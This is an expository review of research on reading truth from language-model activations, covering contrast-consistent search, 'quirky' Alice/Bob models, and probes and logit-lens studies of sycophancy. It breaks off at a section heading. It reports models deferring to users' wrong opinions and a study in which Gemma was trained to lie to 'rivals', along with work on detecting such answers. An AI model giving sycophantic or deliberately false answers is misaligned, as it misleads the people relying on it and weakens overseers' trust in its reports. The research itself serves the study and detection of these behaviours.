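Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The researchers record the model's vector at the last token of each text, by default in the last layer. The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text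 ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. The resulting vectors should still contain the difference between a true text and a false one.

A linear probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

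consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it is zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The confidence term is zero only when one of the texts gets a probability of 0, so it adds 0.25 per pair to that probe's loss. A probe that gives the Canberra pair 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

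Neither term depends on the correct answer, so training needs no labels. But a probe that gives the pair 0.2 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the end that gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. To test whether CCS could find a correct answer the model doesn't give, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most models were robust to this. But the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from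 82.1% to 83.8%.

That CCS result comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. So even in this first test, the result depended on which part of the model the researchers examined. It's less clear that UnifiedQA was imitating errors, because a prefix of correctly answered questions affected it similarly. The model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual.

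### Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) added a character's opinion to prompts about whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after the review it adds "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", at random. It then asks "What do you think?" and ends with one of the two answers. The researchers recorded activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla-70B and used them to train three methods that need no labels: CCS and two simpler ones. All three predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

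Nothing in the CCS loss prevents this. For any yes-no property of a question, let h be 1 where the property holds and 0 where it doesn't. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0, so the loss is at its minimum. The property could be "the review is positive" or "Alice thinks the review is positive". Alice doesn't hold both opinions at once, so her opinion passes the same consistency test as the truth. The property could even be which of two irrelevant words ends the prompt. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", many CCS probes separated the two words perfectly and did no better than chance on the reviews.

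The proof shows that such a probe has the best possible loss, but not that it can be linear or that training will find it. Whether training finds it depends on which property is most prominent in the activity, and here Alice's opinion was more prominent than the review.

This result is more encouraging than it looks, because Chinchilla still represented the correct answer, which was the sentiment of the review. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments. In a plot of the activity, the prompts formed one group for each of Alice's opinions, and each group split further by sentiment. But nothing in CCS favored the sentiment over Alice's opinion. The experiment scored the probes and not Chinchilla's own answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would have agreed with Alice.

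Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt repeats the word in Alice's opinion, not the opinion itself. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. She states no opinion on the final text, so there is no word to match. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

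Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a feature like Alice's opinion has less influence on the probe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, experimented with this repair and many other methods, and found none that was reliable. (Lampinen and colleagues also found CCS failing after long conversations.)

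In one test by Canavan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, had to judge a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, picked at random. The paper calls this "sycophancy", although there is no user for the model to please. Adding the character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 and a different tense by less than 2. The methods included prompting with examples and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, so the problem isn't limited to CCS.

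### Bob's mistakes

Training a probe with labels avoids the problem of choosing among prominent features, but it requires correct answers, which nobody has for the questions where a readout would be most useful. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore tested whether a probe trained where a model is truthful still works where it isn't. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob, such as accepting a sum if its first digit is one too high or taking the most populous city in a region to be its capital.

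In the main experiment, the researchers train a probe on the residual stream from Alice's prompts, using the correct answers as labels, and then apply it to Bob's prompts. Like Garg, they measure how much of the distance between a floor and a ceiling the probe covers.

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his prompts and then graded against the truth. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89, so the best probe, which recovered 89% of the gap, had an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest.

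| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired answers | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression at the last prompt token | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means at the last prompt token | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CCS trained on both characters' questions | not tested | 15% |

The best probe reads two vectors at the answer token, one for each possible answer. The drop in the last row fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument, since including both characters adds properties that a probe can find instead of truth. The averages also hide some tasks where the test hardly worked. On capitals, for example, fine-tuning barely taught the models Bob's rule, so there was almost no gap to recover.

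Middle layers gave the best results. Early layers contained little signal of any kind, while probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output and gave Bob's answer. To pick a layer without using Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one at which a probe's advantage over guessing reached 95% of its maximum, measured on the kind of prompts it was trained on. If guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88.

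The correct answer was still readable in the late layers, even when probes there gave Bob's answer. A probe trained with correct labels on the last layer in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The models also seem to have kept Bob's answer available in Alice's prompts, because probes trained on his answers did not switch to the model's correct output when the researchers applied them there. So the correct answer was not the only one that probes could read in these models.

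Mallen and colleagues also built detectors that flag a suspicious prompt without extracting an answer from it. Each detector learns the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers from Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new prompt differs from that pattern. The best ones distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But one of these scored 0.90 on capitals, where the models had barely learned to make errors, so it may partly have been detecting Bob's name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested more kinds of detector and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

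### What a probe learns from truthful answers

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues noticed that a probe trained with their labels could therefore learn to read either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated this ambiguity in a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be the model's ally or its rival before asking for the bit. Gemma-2-9B received rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The user's claim is an identity cue, unlike Bob's name, but the rival presumably doesn't want the false answer.

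After training, Gemma lied on every rival trial. A truth probe trained only on allies, at the last prompt token and the final layer, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, so it ranked true and false almost perfectly in reverse. Because the answer Gemma should give a rival is always the opposite of the truth, the same probe scored as a detector of that answer has an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. A probe trained on both allies and rivals to predict the true bit scored 1.000 on the same activations. The ally-only probe also reached 1.000 in earlier layers, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found for middle layers.

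The probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples. It may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than something the model inferred. Jayabahu tested this with prompts in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both roles then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, so direct copying is unlikely in this version. However, none of the models lied reliably on these prompts.

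If a probe was trained only on truthful runs, a reversed score is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the truth. The answer probes that Joswin and colleagues used on medical questions had this weakness.

### From Bob to a user with an opinion

The geography teacher's prompt differs from Bob's in ways that matter for a readout. Some of the quirky models' prompts ask "Does Bob think that ...?", so the model may be correctly reporting Bob's belief when its answer is wrong about the city. The teacher asks about the capital itself. The model also has to apply a rule to each question to produce Bob's errors, while the teacher's message contains the wrong answer, which attention heads can copy to the position where the model forms its reply. Finally, Bob's tasks have only two possible answers, so ruling out one identifies the other as correct.

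Fine-tuning may also have made the correct answer easier to find, because it taught the quirky models to answer the same kind of question correctly for Alice. In most runs, it trained only a small set of added weights, which probably left much of the original computation intact. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's share on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. The loss was modest, but retraining a model on one narrow task is still unlike training a chat assistant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals and concluded that the signals in such models are artificially strong relative to those from realistic training.

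Ordinary sycophancy comes from more than one training step. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage in three open model families. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after the next stage, training on preferences between responses. When opinion questions included the user's biography and views, the base models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time and the finished models 92% to 94%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two options at random.

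In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages and found that the origin of sycophancy also depends on the cue. All the base models deferred to claims placed before a multiple-choice question, and a professor's claim moved them more than one from an unreliable source. Pushback without an alternative answer had little effect on base models, but every model with further training gave way to it more often than its base. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers under rebuttals, but some of those rebuttals included justifications and citations.

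Models therefore seem to learn to defer to a stated opinion, the cue in most sycophancy experiments, by learning to predict text. Alice's opinion in Chinchilla is a closer precedent for this deference than Bob's mistakes. Bob's mistakes are more like giving in to pushback, since both come from later training, although the training that makes models give in doesn't normally teach them a fixed rule for being wrong.

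Bob's name has an all-or-nothing effect, while an opinion shifts the model's preference by degrees. Yao and colleagues measure the lead of the model's own answer over the user's, which in this example is log p(Canberra) − log p(Sydney). Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.1 in the plain run, a lead of 2.08. With the teacher's opinion, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.5, and the lead falls to −0.22. This shift of 2.30 is larger than the initial lead, so the model's answer changes to Sydney, whereas a shift of 1.5 would have left Canberra ahead.

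The same change of answer can thus result from slight pressure on a fact the model barely knew or strong pressure on one it knew well, and a probe might find the correct answer more easily in the second case. But weak knowledge doesn't explain every change, because when an objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training changed firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

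Truth probes also transfer less well to sycophancy than the quirky models would suggest, at least in chat models. Ying and colleagues found substantially better transfer between sycophantic answers and other kinds of truth in base models. Further training therefore appears to change how models represent sycophantic answers, even where the models already deferred to users before that training.

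## Do general truth probes detect user-pleasing answers?

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements mostly fail to detect sycophancy. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, because a working probe would remove the need to collect sycophantic answers first. They still think the model has general truth directions. Under their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", some directions separate true from false for almost every kind of statement, others do so for only one kind, and many lie in between. A probe trained on one kind of statement would pick up a mixture of these directions.

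### Isolating a changed answer

Each test pair contains a sycophantic and an honest answer to the same question, with the same expert biography in both. The questions come from 25 MMLU subjects, mostly in science, mathematics and medicine. Ying and colleagues use four invented experts. One is a Stanford physics professor who has considered the question carefully, is confident in her analysis and believes the answer is, for example, (D). The cue therefore combines an identity with a confidently stated opinion.

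Suppose the model answered (A) in the plain run. In the sycophantic case, the professor names (D) and the model switches to (D). In the honest case, she names (A) and the model answers (A). The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't separate the two cases by detecting agreement or using the biography. The cases differ in whether the user's answer matches the one the model gave in the plain run.

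An answer counts as "honest" here if it matches the model's answer in the plain run, which could be wrong. The researchers therefore filtered the data in two ways, keeping either cases where the model was confident (a probability above 0.5) or cases where its original answer was correct. Both filters gave similar results. The model was sycophantic less often when it was confident or correct, so without a filter the sycophantic cases would come disproportionately from questions it barely knew.

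### Five kinds of truth, and two failures

Ying and colleagues trained their probes on five sets of statements, which are true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or by common moral standards. In the first four sets, the user asks for a fact and the assistant answers with a statement such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" or the same sentence with 24. In the moral set, the user describes an action and the assistant calls it wrong or not wrong. The probes are logistic regressions on the residual stream at layer 33 of 80, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's answer.

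Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own kind of statement, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Some also detected lies the model told in role play or while concealing insider trading. But the probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, barely better than guessing. Probes built with earlier methods also failed, including CCS and Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe. A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored 0.60 on definitions.

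The truth probes also failed a test in which the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects false statements, Ying and colleagues label a false statement honest and a true one a lie, which separates literal truth from what the user asked for. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score 0, and one that tracked only compliance would score 1. The truth probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth alone nor compliance alone.

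A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored 0.28 on the ordinary ones. Because its training labels were reversed, this means it ranked ordinary truths above falsehoods 72% of the time, if one reads its scores backwards. Some connection to literal truth therefore survived the role play. (The paper also cites work in which truth probes followed the instructed answer when a prompt told the model to deceive.)

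When the researchers trained a single probe on all the data, it did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. But the joint probe can't be tracking literal truth alone, because it has to classify "Paris is the capital of France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as a lie when the model is playing a dishonest person.

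### Comparing two probes

By ordinary cosine similarity, the probes for most pairs of domains looked unrelated, with values near 0, even where one worked almost perfectly on the other's data. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a version weighted by how the test data vary:

similarity = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

Here a and b are the two probe directions, Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Suppose a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Now suppose the activity has a variance of 9 along the first entry and 1 along the second, and the two vary independently. The top of the fraction becomes 9 − 1 = 8 and each bracket under the root becomes 9 + 1 = 10, so the similarity is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. The probes weight the second entry in opposite directions, but it varies much less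 than the first, so they rank most cases alike.

Llama's vectors have 8,192 entries, but most of the variation in these data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can therefore differ in thousands of directions without affecting their scores. Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

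The fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe with closely correlated scores will also do well. The formula also requires a probe for the target domain, which takes labelled examples, so researchers can't use it to predict in advance that a truth probe will fail on a new kind of lie. The formula's practical lesson is that a near-zero ordinary cosine is weak evidence about whether two behaviours share a representation.

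### Base models and chat models

Further training partly causes the failure. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of truth, excluding moral truth, and tested them on sycophantic answers in base and chat versions of the same models. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The weighted similarity between truth and sycophancy probes also fell.

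These figures come from probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, which is one reason the 70B chat model scores 0.62 here and about 0.55 there. In two Qwen2.5 models, the gap between the base and chat versions appears only with the stronger penalty. A lightly penalised probe can fit details of its training statements that don't generalise, so 0.55 may understate what a truth probe can detect, but even a probe that scored 0.74 would be a poor detector.

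The researchers suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. It could also be a side effect, since the same training changes both the answers and the representations, and the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other. Yao and colleagues found that base models also defer to stated opinions, so deference can occur without the truth direction moving this far.

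### What the failure shows

The probes may have failed because of the answer format. They were trained on full statements, but a sycophantic answer is more like "I believe the best answer is (D)", and its truth depends on the text of option D, several lines earlier. Averaging over the whole answer also mixes the letter with tokens that are the same in an honest answer.

Two results suggest that format isn't the full explanation. The probes worked on "This is wrong", which also depends on something earlier in the conversation. Probes in base models also reached 0.74 on option letters, so the letters alone can't explain the lower score in chat models. However, the paper lacks a simple control, which is to test the same probe on correct and incorrect letters with no expert in the prompt. If the probe failed there too, we couldn't attribute its failure under pressure to the pressure.

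AUROC could also hide a signal because it pools questions. Suppose a probe gives honest answers to three questions the scores 6, 3 and 0, and the matching sycophantic answers 5, 2 and −1. It ranks the honest answer higher on every question. But AUROC compares every honest answer with every sycophantic one, including those to different questions, and the honest answer scores higher in only six of these nine comparisons, giving an AUROC of 0.67. With 100 questions spaced the same way, AUROC falls to 0.505 even though the probe still ranks every pair correctly. The matched pairs in this dataset would allow a comparison within each question, which is what matters in the geography teacher example, where the test is whether Canberra still scores above Sydney.

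Ying and colleagues favour the explanation that the signal has moved. In support of this, a probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95 on held-out examples at the same layer and tokens. Both members of each pair agree with the user, so this probe must detect something related to the model's own answer. It could be detecting that "(D)" is false, or that the model is less confident when an expert contradicts it than when an expert supports it. The design can't separate these possibilities. Either way, the activity retains some trace of the conflict after the model has agreed, although this doesn't show that a probe could identify which other letter the model had preferred.

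### What the joint probe learned

A probe can classify both truth and sycophancy correctly without finding a feature they share. Suppose that for ordinary statements, the first entry of a vector is 1 for true and −1 for false, and the second is always 0. For sycophancy data, the first entry is always 0, and the second is 1 for honest answers and −1 for sycophantic ones. A truth probe with weights (1, 0) scores every sycophancy example 0, so its AUROC on that data is 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both sets perfectly, but only by adding two separate detectors together.

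Baez and colleagues compared how models give in to pushback on facts and on opinions, using activations at the token that ends the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for the two behaviours were nearly at right angles (a cosine of −0.11), and a probe trained on opinions scored 0.70 on facts. Yet a joint probe, trained on half of each dataset, scored 0.92 on both. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine of 0.84, so the joint probe may well have found something shared in that model.

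The most relevant test for the truth data is the comparison of base and chat models, which measured whether training a probe on several kinds of truth helps it detect sycophancy it hasn't seen. The probe scored only 0.62 on the 70B chat model. The joint probe's success therefore depends on having sycophantic examples in its training data.

Ying and colleagues also tried to separate the general and specific parts. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the data, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction alone classified between 85% and 100% of cases correctly in every domain. After removing the general directions, they could still find directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others. So directions of both kinds exist in the data, but the general ones could still be sums of specific ones, a possibility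 the researchers raise.

They raise it because of a steering experiment, in which they added a direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15. For each factual question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it increased the log-probability of both answers but increased the wrong answer's more. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even further.

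These effects are tiny. A change of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and the largest effects were on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The experiment therefore suggests that the model doesn't use the general direction to recall facts. Because the questions didn't include a user's opinion, it doesn't test whether moving along that direction would help the model keep its answer when an expert disagrees.

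Transfer sometimes works. Pandey trained probes to detect a user's error at the last token of the prompt, and they scored 0.83 to 0.85 on plain false statements in three of four models. But transfer is unreliable enough to matter for studies that assume it. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026), for example, trains truth probes on neutral prompts and uses them to pick out the sycophantic answers in which the model supposedly knows the user is wrong. If such probes can miss what the model represents, that selection needs to be checked separately.

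### Training on sycophancy itself

Researchers can instead train a probe directly on sycophantic examples, rather than transfer a general truth probe. These probes score very well, but their scores depend on what the sycophantic examples are contrasted with.

Genadi and colleagues trained their probe to separate cases where Gemma-3-4B dropped a correct answer after pushback from cases where it kept one. The probe was 99.6% accurate at layer 15, though the paper doesn't name the token position. Because the model gave way in every positive case and in no negative case, the probe could succeed by detecting that the model gave way, or the apology that often comes with it, without representing which answer is right. The 11% of questions on which the model gave way and ended up correct could settle whether it does, because a probe for false answers should treat them differently from questions on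 which the model gave way and ended up wrong.

They also compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful direction" that Li and colleagues had derived from single answers. The two had a mean cosine of −0.22 in the attention heads, and about a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both. These are ordinary cosines, so they are weak evidence that the two behaviours are separate. Steering gives stronger evidence. Pushing Gemma along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate both before and after the pushback, but it abandoned correct answers as often as it did without steering. With selected heads steered away from sycophancy, Gemma abandoned 34.4% of its correct answers instead of 40.7%, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 25.0% instead of 51.7%.

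Steering the residual stream, where the probe detected sycophancy almost perfectly, left Gemma's sycophancy rate at 41.2%. A probe this accurate can therefore be almost useless for changing the model's behaviour.

### Honest agreement as a control

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. In a typical prompt, a mathematics professor says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. Repeating the 5 is sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating a professor's correct answer of 6 is genuine agreement. The researchers kept only questions the model knew, which meant that in a neutral prompt the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and the model gave it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

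After this filter, the models almost never agreed with a false claim on their own, so the researchers supplied the replies. The activity therefore comes from a model processing a sycophantic reply that it probably wouldn't have written. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out the pressure that makes a model agree with a false claim.

The probes read the residual stream at the token that ends the reply, and their performance depended heavily on that position. At layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC there was 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for general claims, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 two tokens earlier.

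In early layers, the activity differed between agreement and disagreement but not between sycophantic and genuine agreement. An early-layer classifier in Llama-3.3-70B recognised almost every disagreement, but labelled 42% of the sycophantic agreements genuine and 51% of the genuine ones sycophantic. In late layers, both error rates were below 8%. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of 0.99 in the first ten layers. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back after layer 30. The same pattern appeared in all five chat models.

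Both replies repeat what the user said, so separating them requires some representation of whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore in effect trained a truth probe on conversations. Their result fits with Ying and colleagues' finding that the information is present, whether or not a probe trained on plain statements would find it. The two kinds of agreement also responded separately to steering. Adding the sycophantic direction in Qwen3-30B raised agreement with false claims by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the other behaviours changed by about 1 point. But on harder questions, steering against sycophancy only reduced the model's agreement with the user's misconceptions from 49.8% to 45.3%.

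To see why honest agreement matters as a control, imagine a probe that detects agreement and nothing else. It ranks a sycophantic answer above every disagreement and ties with every honest agreement. Ties count as half in AUROC. If h is the share of honest agreements among the negative examples, the probe scores

AUROC = (1 − h) × 1 + h × 0.5 = 1 − h/2

With no honest agreements, it gets a perfect score while representing nothing about the facts.

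Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the conversations with professors. Honest agreements made up 29% of their negative examples. Their best probe used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the reply. It scored 0.976 on the kinds of facts it was trained on and 0.879 on arithmetic. By the formula, a probe that detected only agreement would score 0.855.

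Even if the probe separated every disagreement perfectly, its score of 0.976 on familiar facts would require an AUROC of at least 0.92 between sycophantic and honest agreement, so it does more than detect agreement there. The same calculation for arithmetic, assuming the same share of honest agreements, gives a minimum of only 0.58. Bajwa and Poesio didn't score the two kinds of agreement separately and acknowledge that their results may partly reflect the repeated answer.

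The strictest version uses only honest agreements as negative examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) constructed up to a million conversations in which the user states a claim and the assistant agrees in identical words, whether the claim is true or false. Their main probe reads all layers and scores every token. Its error (1 − AUROC) fell steadily with model size across seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For plain true and false statements, the error was roughly 0.15 × N^−0.22, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, so each doubling cut it by about 14%. Error on the sycophancy conversations followed a curve of the same form with its own constants.

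The claims concern facts such as which army somebody served in. Larger models have learned more of these facts, which probably explains some of the improvement. As in the other scripted conversations, the models did not generate the agreeing answers themselves.

The table shows the score a probe could get in each design by detecting only agreement. For Genadi and colleagues, "agreement" means giving in to the pushback.

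| Study | Honest agreements among negatives | AUROC from agreement alone | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | none | 1.00 | the model |
| Bajwa and Poesio | 29% | 0.86 | supplied |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues (Llama-3.3-70B) | a third | 0.83 | supplied |
| Wu and Wei | all | 0.50 | supplied |
| Ying and colleagues | all | 0.50 | the model |

Only Ying and colleagues combine the full control with answers that the model itself gave. Their sycophancy probe's score of above 0.95 is therefore better evidence than the 99.6% from Gemma that something about the model's own answer remains readable while it agrees with a user. However, to find this signal, the researchers needed examples in which they already knew that the model had changed its answer.

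## At which layers does the answer turn towards the user's?

Researchers read the model's activity just before the answer, one layer at a time, to see whether and when the user's answer overtakes the correct one. A probe that detects a sycophantic answer doesn't show this. If the model retrieves Canberra and then overrides it, Canberra should rank above Sydney until Sydney overtakes it in a later layer, whereas a model that never retrieves Canberra should not rank it first at any layer.

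Researchers first tracked how a model's answer changes across layers in experiments without a user. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed models up to 40 example texts with wrong labels and then had them classify a new text. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so in a sentiment task every positive example was labelled "negative". They used the logit lens to see which label the model favoured at each layer.

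In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, correct and wrong examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Averaged over 14 datasets, it ended at 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. Skipping every layer after the 16th raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7% and barely changed accuracy with correct ones. With wrong examples, the middle layers therefore favoured the right label more often than the full model did. The two accuracies diverged at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

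In GPT-J, the late attention heads caused most of the accuracy loss from wrong examples. Skipping only these heads gave an accuracy of 47.6% with wrong examples, while skipping only the late MLPs, which transform the vector at each token position separately, gave 38.0%. Some of the heads copied labels from earlier examples, and removing five of them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples. Skipping the late layers helped much less in GPT-NeoX-20B, raising accuracy by less than one percentage point.

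This looks only partly like overruling, because GPT-J was already 16 points less accurate with wrong examples than with correct ones at layer 16, and the gap grew to 28 points by the final layer. Forty consistently relabelled examples also amount to an instruction, so a model that continues the pattern may have correctly inferred what the labels mean in this prompt. The geography teacher's single wrong answer doesn't establish such a pattern.

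### A turn without a lead

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts in which the user states an opinion, but gives no biography, before an MMLU question. They read the logits, the raw scores from the output step, for the four options at the position just before the answer. They then converted these into decision scores, which run from 0 for the lowest logit to 1 for the highest.

Suppose that at some layer the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 4. The range is 5 − 1 = 4, so A's decision score is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, B's is 1, C's is 0 and D's is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If the user named B and the correct answer is D, the two answers have close scores, but their probabilities among the four options are 70% for B and 26% for D. Logits of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 would produce the same decision scores, with probabilities of 30% for B and 27% for D.

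In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's was strongly favoured, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. At layers 16 to 19, the correct answer came to be favoured when the opinion was absent, but when it was present the user's answer did, becoming dominant at about layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shift towards the user's answer came at about layer 22 of 28.

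Under pressure, the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer of Llama, whereas in GPT-J, later layers undid some of what the middle layers had got right. But the Llama curve is an average, and the paper doesn't mention limiting it to questions Llama could answer correctly or to cases where its answer changed. Including questions where Llama kept its answer could hide a different pattern on those where it switched to the user's.

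The paper also describes a second, deeper stage of sycophancy. The evidence for it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the logit lens gives a token in the plain and pressured runs. Wang and colleagues report that the divergence between p and q peaks around layer 23 in Llama, after the answer turns towards the user's at layer 19. They conclude that the model first changes its preference and then reorganises its internal representation. But they give the peak as layer 32 when they choose where to patch, and the published version still contains both numbers.

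Even a clear peak at layer 23 would be weak evidence for a second stage, because the divergence compares output distributions rather than the underlying vectors. It comes from the same logit lens as the decision score and differs mainly in being sensitive to the size of the logits. In the example above, if D has a logit of 5 and B has 4 in the plain run, and the opinion swaps them, the divergence over the four options is 0.44. If the logits are ten times smaller, the same swap gives only 0.003, although the decision scores change by the same amount. A slight preference for the user's answer that later layers amplify would therefore show up in the decision score earlier than in the divergence.

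Wang and colleagues then used activation patching at layer 32 of Llama. Copying activity from the plain run into the pressured run reduced agreement with the user by 36% (apparently percentage points). Copying it in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. Patching at layer 27 of Qwen also changed agreement in both directions.

But layer 32 is Llama's last, where a patch only copies the other run's answer, so the patch would work no matter which layer the turn happened at. The numbers are also consistent with copying. Without patching, Llama agreed with 46% to 49% of wrong opinions from users who described their expertise, about the same as the 47% that the patch produced. A fall of 36 points would leave about 11%, the rate at which a model that gets two thirds of the questions right would pick a given wrong option anyway. Locating the turn requires patching earlier layers and distinguishing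 the arrival of the user's opinion from the model's choice of an answer.

### Swapping the letters

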